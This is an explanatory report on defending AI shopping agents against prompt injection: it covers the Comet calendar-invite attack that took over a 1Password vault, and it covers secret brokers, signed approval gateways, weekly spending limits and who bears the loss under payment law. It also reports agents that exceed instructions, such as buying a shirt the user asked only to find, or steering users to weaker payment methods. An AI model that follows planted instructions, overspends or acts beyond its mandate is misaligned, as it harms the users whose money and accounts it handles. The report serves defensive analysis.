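A password manager can increase the damage if the agent can operate it. In March 2026, The Decoder reported that researchers at Zenity Labs had used a malicious calendar invitation to make Perplexity's Comet browser take over a user's entire 1Password account. The vault was unlocked in the same browser that the agent controlled. Perplexity and 1Password released fixes, but users had to enable some of them. OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026) also notes that the default settings left some weaknesses unfixed.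 The 1Password extension now hides its controls in any tab that an agent is operating. No outside group seems to have published a test of 1Password's newer integration with Claude.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a broker, Corvic Security Vault, which the researchers' own company makes. They tested it from inside the environment where an agent's code runs. A request to GitHub succeeded, although they could not find the key in the program's settings, its files or its own copy of the request. The vault did not send the key to any of the other sites they tried. All 16 checks came out as intended, but the researchers call this a small functional test, and they did not try redirects or an attack on the approved site.

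Kenney and colleagues also rated each threat with and without a vault, on a scale that goes up to 25. A vault lowered their rating for a secret pasted into a chat from 25 to 4. It lowered the rating for a connection with more permissions than it needs only from 20 to 15, because a hidden key still permits everything it did before. These are the judgments of people who sell a vault, but even they rate it as little help against excessive permissions.

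A broker can protect other private data in a similar way. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) replaces an invoice with a reference number and a short summary. The agent can ask to send the invoice to someone, but separate software retrieves it only if the request exactly matches one approved under the policy. In tests, the share of cases with a data leak fell from 94% to 3%, and the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 70% to 61%. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, so the effect on current agents may differ.

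### Short-lived tokens, sandboxes and separate accounts

Least privilege means giving a component only the access its current task requires. An agent looking for a delivery notice needs to read mail for a few minutes, but doesn't need to send or delete anything. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing, so a deceived agent with the reading token can't send messages.

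A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful. 1Password's integration with Codex gives a program a key only for a single run or session. A token that expires in ten minutes won't help a thief who finds it in a log the next day, but an attacker whose software is waiting for it may have time to use it. The builder also has to keep any refresh token out of the agent's reach.

Sandboxing, which stopped AgentWorm from persisting, can limit which files and network addresses the agent's tools reach. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows email, a deceived agent can still send private data in a plausible message.

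Separate accounts protect users even when every other control fails. If the agent has its own mailbox and the user forwards only shop emails to it, the agent never receives password-reset links for the user's bank. If a separate payment account holds $200, the agent can spend no more than that from it, provided the account has no overdraft and can't draw money from the main account. However, the user has to forward mail and move money by hand, which is some of the work people want an agent to do.

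### What makes an approval sound

Many products ask the user to approve actions that software can't judge by fixed rules. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) require that a deceived agent be unable to produce this approval and that the approval be tied to the exact action that follows.

A "yes" in the agent's chat fails the first condition if the agent, or anyone else who can write there, could supply it. Approval of a whole task fails the second because it doesn't fix the payee or the amount. European payment rules similarly require that people paying online see the amount and the payee, and the approval becomes invalid if either changes. AP2's mandates similarly tie an approval to one basket.

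The researchers built a system that meets both conditions. For the shoe order, it would work as follows:

1. The agent asks to pay $110 to a named shop. A gateway, running on a separate computer that the agent can't control, stores the full request.
2. The gateway's own code produces the approval screen from the stored request. The screen shows the action, every recipient and the amount. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
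3. The user approves on a phone. The phone signs a hash of the request with a passkey, a signing key that stays on the device.
4. The gateway checks the signature and carries out the stored request once. If the agent sends a changed version, the gateway treats it as a new request.

An approval screen can stop far more attacks if the gateway writes it instead of the agent. The researchers simulated 609 attacks in which the agent described one action while requesting another. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw only the agent's description, compared with 3% when the gateway wrote the screen. The 3% is a best case because the simulated approver always compared the screen with the user's task, which no person does perfectly. For a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation, the gateway's screen helped only after the researchers removed that explanation from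 it.

They also tested 15 current language models as approvers, since some products now use a model in place of a person. The models refused 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the gateway's screen. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The researchers put the figure at about 2% without those cases.

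Approving on a phone gave no measurable advantage over a trustworthy screen on the agent's own computer. But none of the experiments involved an attacker who controlled that computer's display, which is the main danger a phone guards against. The phone's signature also gives a bank evidence of what the user approved.

Many developer tools fall short of these requirements. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software frameworks for running agents and found none that produces an approval record an outsider can verify. They were able to test eight of the frameworks for whether an action could change after it was approved, and in four it could.

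### Users who approve by habit

A person who has approved 50 harmless purchases may approve the next one without reading it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users will approve unsafe actions. A fingerprint check doesn't prevent this, because it proves who approved the payment but not whether they read the screen.

Asking the user to approve fewer actions can help if the system still asks about the right ones. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a user who became less careful with every request. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Under the last policy, most of the successful attacks used actions that the system no longer asked about. These percentages are weak evidence about real people, because no human took part in any of the tests and the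 order of the three policies changed with how quickly the researchers made the simulated user tire.

Their gateway also limits how often an agent can ask for approval, and locks it out after three refusals. In the simulation, an agent that kept asking still got approval in roughly half the trials. A spending limit is more dependable against repeated requests because it applies no matter how many times the user says yes.

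### The shoe purchase with a weekly limit

Suppose the user sets three limits in the wallet's own settings, which the agent can't open: at most $120 per purchase, at most $200 a week, and approved merchants only. The wallet holds the real card, and the agent can only request payments. Let S be the total that the wallet has approved in the past seven days, and v the amount of a new request. The wallet pays only if all of these are true:

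- v ≤ $120
- S + v ≤ $200
- the merchant is on the user's list

The table follows a week in which an attacker controls everything the agent requests, starting from S = $0:

| Day | Request | Wallet's decision | Total for the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $110 to an approved shoe shop | Pays | $110 |
| Tuesday | $45 to a fake shop | Refuses, since the merchant isn't on the list | $110 |
| Wednesday | $150 to the approved shop | Refuses, since it exceeds $120 | $110 |
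| Thursday | $110 to the approved shop | Refuses, since the total would be $220 | $110 |
| Friday | $85 to the approved shop | Pays | $195 |

The attacker can't get more than $200 in any seven-day period. When the wallet considers the last payment of such a period, S already includes every earlier payment in that period, so the wallet will refuse the last one if it would take the total above $200. This holds even if the attacker completely controls the model, because the model doesn't take part in the calculation.

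The weekly limit prevents the agent from overspending through repeated purchases, which the limit per purchase can't do. With only the $120 limit per purchase, the agent could make ten purchases of $110 and spend $1,100. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, splitting a payment into small parts always succeeded without a limit on the total and never succeeded with one.

The result depends on how the wallet counts:

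- The seven days must be a moving period. If the total resets every Monday, an attacker can take $200 on Sunday and another $200 the next day.
- The wallet must count a payment as soon as it approves it. Otherwise two requests for $110 that arrive together could both pass.
- The amount must include delivery, tax and any later charges, such as the renewal of a subscription.
- The wallet must identify the merchant from the payment company's records, since a fake shop can display any name on its page.

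The limit is also per week. If the user doesn't check the statement for four weeks, the loss can reach $800.

### Harms that the limit doesn't bound

The $200 limit covers only payments that pass through the wallet. If the agent is signed in to a shop that has the user's card on file, it can buy there without going through the wallet. It can also spend from a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet that it can reach in some other way. The user therefore has to remove saved cards from those shops or keep the agent signed out of them.

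An agent can still make a bad purchase from an approved shop. A planted review could make it buy shoes in the wrong size, or a gift card whose code it then sends to the attacker. If the approved merchant is a marketplace, the agent can also buy from any dishonest seller there. The merchant list doesn't prevent these losses, although they count towards the $200.

Other harms don't involve the card. A deceived agent that reads mail can send out medical letters or work documents. It can also pass on a reset link that lets a thief into another account, where the thief could spend money that the wallet doesn't control. It may send insulting messages in the user's name, delete files, or accept an agreement that commits the user to later payments. A builder needs a separate restriction for each of these, such as a mail token that can't send.

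### Costs in convenience, failed tasks and engineering

A list of approved merchants would have protected the user from the fake shops in earlier tests, but it would also exclude an honest shop that sells the same shoes for $80. The user can add that shop, but then has to judge whether it is genuine, perhaps from the agent's description alone.

Privacy controls also add questions for the user to answer. Remembering earlier answers reduced the number GAAP asked from 3.8 to 1.5 per task, and from 57 to seven in one early task.

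Rigid plans can fail on ordinary shopping. In one of Stanley and colleagues' tests, the agent's plan included a rule never to repeat the checkout step, a sensible precaution against paying twice. The shop then asked for a one-time code and a second checkout attempt, so the agent never completed the purchase. In another test, the plan called for a model to find the latest email about a password reset. The model picked one from an unsafe sender, and the agent, following the plan, used it without further checks.

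These designs are also slower and more expensive to run. Across two sets of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, GAAP raised the cost from $28 to $81 and the average time per task from 28 to 188 seconds. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used nearly three times as much text as an unprotected agent on a typical task.

Much of the engineering work is describing tools precisely. CaMeL's planning model has to write code for results it never receives, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to document the exact format of every tool's output. GAAP needs a description of who receives the data in each tool call, and Stanley and colleagues hope that volunteers will build a shared library of these descriptions. Even a simple broker has to be set up carefully for each service. One connection that Kenney and colleagues tested leaked nothing but didn't work, because the vault put the key in the wrong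 part of the request.

A spending limit is much easier to build than a system like CaMeL, since the wallet only has to add up payments and check a list. A small company could start with the limit and narrow permissions, and add such a system only if its agent also needs to act on private mail or files.

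## Who bears the loss when an agent is tricked

A wallet's weekly limit can keep a user's exposure to $200, but someone still has to bear whatever a deceived agent spends. Suppose a planted review sent the shoe buyer's agent to a fake shop, which took $110 and shipped nothing. The thief owes the money but has probably disappeared, which leaves the user, the banks, the payment processor and the agent builder. Payment law could treat the $110 in three ways:

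- **Unauthorised payment.** The user never agreed to pay this shop, so the charge resembles one on a stolen card.
- **Authorised payment induced by fraud.** The user gave the agent authority to pay, and the thief tricked it into using that authority.
- **Faulty purchase.** The user bought shoes through an agent, and the seller didn't deliver them.

Lawmakers wrote the main US, EU and UK payment rules before people had AI agents, so banks and courts have to fit agents into categories meant for people.

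### What the user can recover

The user's chance of a refund depends on the category and on how the agent paid:

| Payment | Most the user bears if it was unauthorised | If it was authorised but the shop was fake |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card | $50 | Refund as a billing error |
| US debit card | $50 or $500, or more if reported very late | Possible chargeback |
| US bank transfer | Same as debit card | Usually no right to a refund |
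| EU card | €50, unless grossly negligent | Possible chargeback |
| UK bank transfer | £35, unless grossly negligent | Refund of up to £85,000, less an excess of up to £100 |
| Cryptocurrency | Often everything | Often everything |

In a chargeback, the user's bank takes the money back from the shop's bank under the card network's rules.

With a US credit card, the user has a better claim for undelivered goods than for an unauthorised payment. Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, counts a charge as unauthorised only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent that the user has given a card seems to have at least apparent authority. If goods aren't delivered as agreed, however, the regulation treats the charge as a billing error, and it shouldn't matter whether a person or an agent chose the shop. The user has to write to the card issuer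 within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge.

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers debit cards and bank transfers. It protects users from transfers that someone else started without actual authority. However, this protection excludes transfers by a person to whom the user gave the card or password, unless the user has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. Under the official commentary, the user is fully liable even if that person exceeds the user's instructions. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, describes sharing a password as a transfer of liability under Regulation E.

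How Regulation E applies is clearer for a human helper than for an agent, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A bank could argue that the user gave the password to the agent's builder, or that the user made the payment with the agent as a tool. The user could reply that the thief started the transfer, without any authority, by planting the review that tricked the agent. No court seems to have settled the question. The user has a stronger claim if the thief tricks the agent into revealing a password and uses it directly, because the commentary on the regulation treats transfers by someone who obtained access through fraud as unauthorised.

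Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. A user who approves a fake shop's basket with a fingerprint has consented, even though the shop lied. If the agent paid while the user was away, authorisation depends on whether the user's earlier approval covered the payment. If a payment was unauthorised and the bank didn't require strong authentication, such as a password plus a phone code, the customer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently.

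Britain goes further for people tricked into making bank transfers. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims for domestic transfers, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. A bank may deduct up to £100, so someone who lost £85 on shoes could get nothing back. The rules also define the fraud as deceiving the customer, so a bank could argue that they don't apply when only the customer's agent was deceived. EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in November 2025 on rules that would make banks refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, but this refund would not cover a purchase from a fake shoe shop.

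Cryptocurrency gives the user the least protection. No bank can reverse a completed transfer, although the company behind a dollar-pegged coin can sometimes freeze stolen coins before the thief moves them. In January 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed applying the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to some cryptocurrency payments, but it withdrew the proposal that May.

### When the shop is honest and the agent is wrong

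An agent may also buy the wrong size from a real shop. EU and UK consumers can cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so they can undo many of an agent's mistakes. US federal law gives no such right for ordinary online purchases, so the user depends on the shop's returns policy.

An agent's mistake doesn't necessarily undo a contract it makes. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract even if nobody reviewed its actions. The act lets a person escape the effects of some errors they make while dealing with a company's automated system, but it has no equivalent provision for errors made by the person's own agent.

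### Where regulators have addressed agents

Regulators have mostly asked questions so far. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a February 2026 draft paper by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on how an agent can prove its authority. NIST's initial work would cover agents inside organisations and leave consumer agents for later. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, has warned firms about agents acting "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority", but that guidance concerns the firms' own procedures.

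In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act. It would generally require agents acting for users under limited, revocable authority to keep records of their actions. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that authority. The records would make disputes easier to investigate but would not determine who pays.

California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority is conducting the Mills Review, and The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* calls on it to address the gaps that merchants face.

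### The six banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, six banks jointly published principles for shopping by AI agents. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters story, lists Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank. Commonwealth Bank owns ASB, so the group represents five independent companies.

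The banks reported that customers were enthusiastic about agents but feared that they would buy the wrong thing, overspend or lose money to fraud. Customers also didn't know whether they would be protected, or whom to contact if something went wrong. The banks warned of two practices in particular:

- Agents ask for customers' card details and type them directly into websites.
- Agents steer users towards payment methods with weaker protections.

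The second practice could cost the shoe buyer the whole $110. An agent that chooses a bank transfer or cryptocurrency because it is cheaper could give up the user's best claim to a refund before anything goes wrong.

The banks want to discuss requirements with policymakers. Companies would have to disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction, explain more about how agents make decisions, and protect customer data. Consumers and merchants would be free to choose among services, and different systems would have to work together. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that the banks also want an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do.

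These requests would help customers, but they also suit the banks, which handle many of the disputes and want better evidence. The banks also have competitors to consider, as payment companies and financial start-ups were already pressing ahead with the technology (Pizzolato, 2026, *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*).

### A valid token and an instruction not to buy

A shop may have good evidence that an agent can use an account and still not know what the user wanted. In Luitel's example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The agent company has a record of the instruction. The shop has an order made through the user's account with a valid access token that the user may have approved weeks earlier. The payment service has a record of the charge. Even if all three records are accurate, none of them connects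 the charge to the task.

Luitel proposes a chain of evidence that would work like this:

1. The agent company signs a record that links the user's account, the agent and this particular task.
2. It keeps the user's original words and turns them into limits that other software can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase". The user approves this version before the agent starts.
3. A temporary reference number travels with every request, and each company stores it.
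4. At checkout, the shop checks the signed limits and refuses the order because they don't allow a purchase.
5. Each company keeps its records in a form that reveals later changes.

This would probably have stopped the shirt purchase, since an honest shop has no reason to skip the check. A fake shop would skip it, so the bank or wallet would have to make the same check before releasing money. The proposal also works only if the limits are right. If the agent company's software turns "find a shirt" into permission to buy one and the user approves without noticing, the shop will accept the order. The user's original words would at least show an investigator where the mistake occurred.

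### What a signed mandate could prove

AP2's signed mandates supply part of this evidence. How much they prove depends on what the parties dispute:

- **The user denies approving the basket.** A mandate signed with the user's own key is strong evidence that they did. If the agent builder signed for the user, the mandate mainly proves that the builder reported an approval.
- **The agent exceeded its limits.** If the user approved at most $100 and the agent signed for $110, the two mandates expose the difference. The user can then argue that the shop or wallet should have refused the payment.
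- **The user asked only for a search.** A missing purchase mandate supports the user. It would be better evidence if shops normally refused agents' orders that came without one.
- **A planted review misled the agent.** The mandate doesn't record why the agent chose a shop. An investigator would need the pages that entered the agent's context, which the builder may have deleted to protect the user's privacy.

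A mandate can hurt a deceived user, because if the fake shop was within the approved limits, the valid signature helps the bank argue that the user authorised the payment. EU law offers some protection, since a bank's record of the use of a card or other payment instrument is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

Mastercard, whose Verifiable Intent system is similar to AP2, writes that an agent's payment may be "technically authorized" while leaving open whether it reflects what the user intended. Luitel points out that AP2 also doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

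### Banks' terms put the agent's actions on the customer

Wells Fargo changed its online banking terms on 24 November 2026. Under the new terms, the bank may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer (Wells Fargo, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes stronger language from the agreement itself, which counts an agent's transactions as authorised by the customer "without further verification". The bank can also block such tools.

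The change extends an approach that Wells Fargo already took to human helpers. The May 2026 version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for a delegate's transactions, including ones they "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this. That exception matters because US consumers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. If a court decides that a payment caused by a planted review is unauthorised, a bank's terms can't make the customer bear more of the loss than the act allows. The terms will have more effect where the law treats the payment as authorised.

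Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that other banks have also tightened their terms while building their own assistants. Banks mainly argue that they can't vet the agents. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that major US banks have detected agents operating in customers' accounts, often because customers shared passwords in breach of the banks' terms. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, sees possible gaps in how the two main consumer payment acts apply to agents, but does not call for immediate new regulation. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect the issue to test those laws and lead to litigation.

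### Agent companies, merchants and consumer advocates

Agent companies give users controls over purchases but accept little financial responsibility for mistakes. When OpenAI introduced checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025, it described ChatGPT as the user's agent and left orders, payments and delivery to the merchant. That works when a real shop sends the wrong size, but not when a fake shop ignores complaints. OpenAI's general US consumer terms from December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under that cap, someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, even after proving that OpenAI was at fault. Separate terms for a wallet or agent can change this, and some countries' consumer laws restrict such caps.

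OpenAI has sometimes reduced the risk by limiting what its agent can do. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025) notes that ChatGPT Agent needed the user's approval for purchases and that OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers. Refusing transfers kept users away from a payment method with weak protection against fake shops.

Merchants worry about paying for a mistake they didn't make. If an agent orders the wrong shoes from an honest shop and the user disputes the charge, the shop can lose the sale and the cost of delivery. In a Payments Association survey of 100 senior finance and risk managers at British online retailers, many were preparing for agents, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed.

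Consumer advocates want payment companies to bear more of the losses from fraud. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, has long urged Congress to extend the Electronic Fund Transfer Act to payments that people were tricked into making. If the extended law protected only a deceived "consumer", it would be unclear whether it covered a shopper when a thief had deceived only the shopper's agent, as it is under Britain's reimbursement rules.

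The agent builder should arguably share the loss, because it chooses the model, decides whether to warn it about scams, and can require approval for purchases from new shops, whereas the bank sees only a payment. But a builder that had to refund every bad purchase might block small honest shops, and some users would falsely blame the agent for purchases they regretted. Reliable records of the user's instructions would make shared liability easier to apply.

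### Escrow, collateral and insurance

An insurer could cover losses that payment law leaves with the user. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, describes the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal from researchers at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two smaller companies. It has three parts:

- An escrow account holds the agent company's fee until someone verifies that the agent has done its work.
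- The agent company posts collateral before its agent can access the user's money.
- Optionally, an underwriter charges a premium and promises to reimburse the user if the agent fails.

In the shoe purchase, withholding the agent's fee would do little, because the $110 has already gone to the shop. The underwriter's promise could cover that loss, but the researchers acknowledge that setting the premium is the main obstacle. If one in 1,000 currency exchanges of $10,000 ended in a total loss, the premium would have to average at least $10 per exchange, before the underwriter's costs. But nobody has good figures for how often deployed agents lose money, and past losses may not predict future ones well, because attackers keep changing their methods.

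Because so many agents run the same model, a single attack could also cause many losses at once, which most car accidents don't. An insurer would need enough capital to pay all those claims, or would have to cap its total payout for any one attack.
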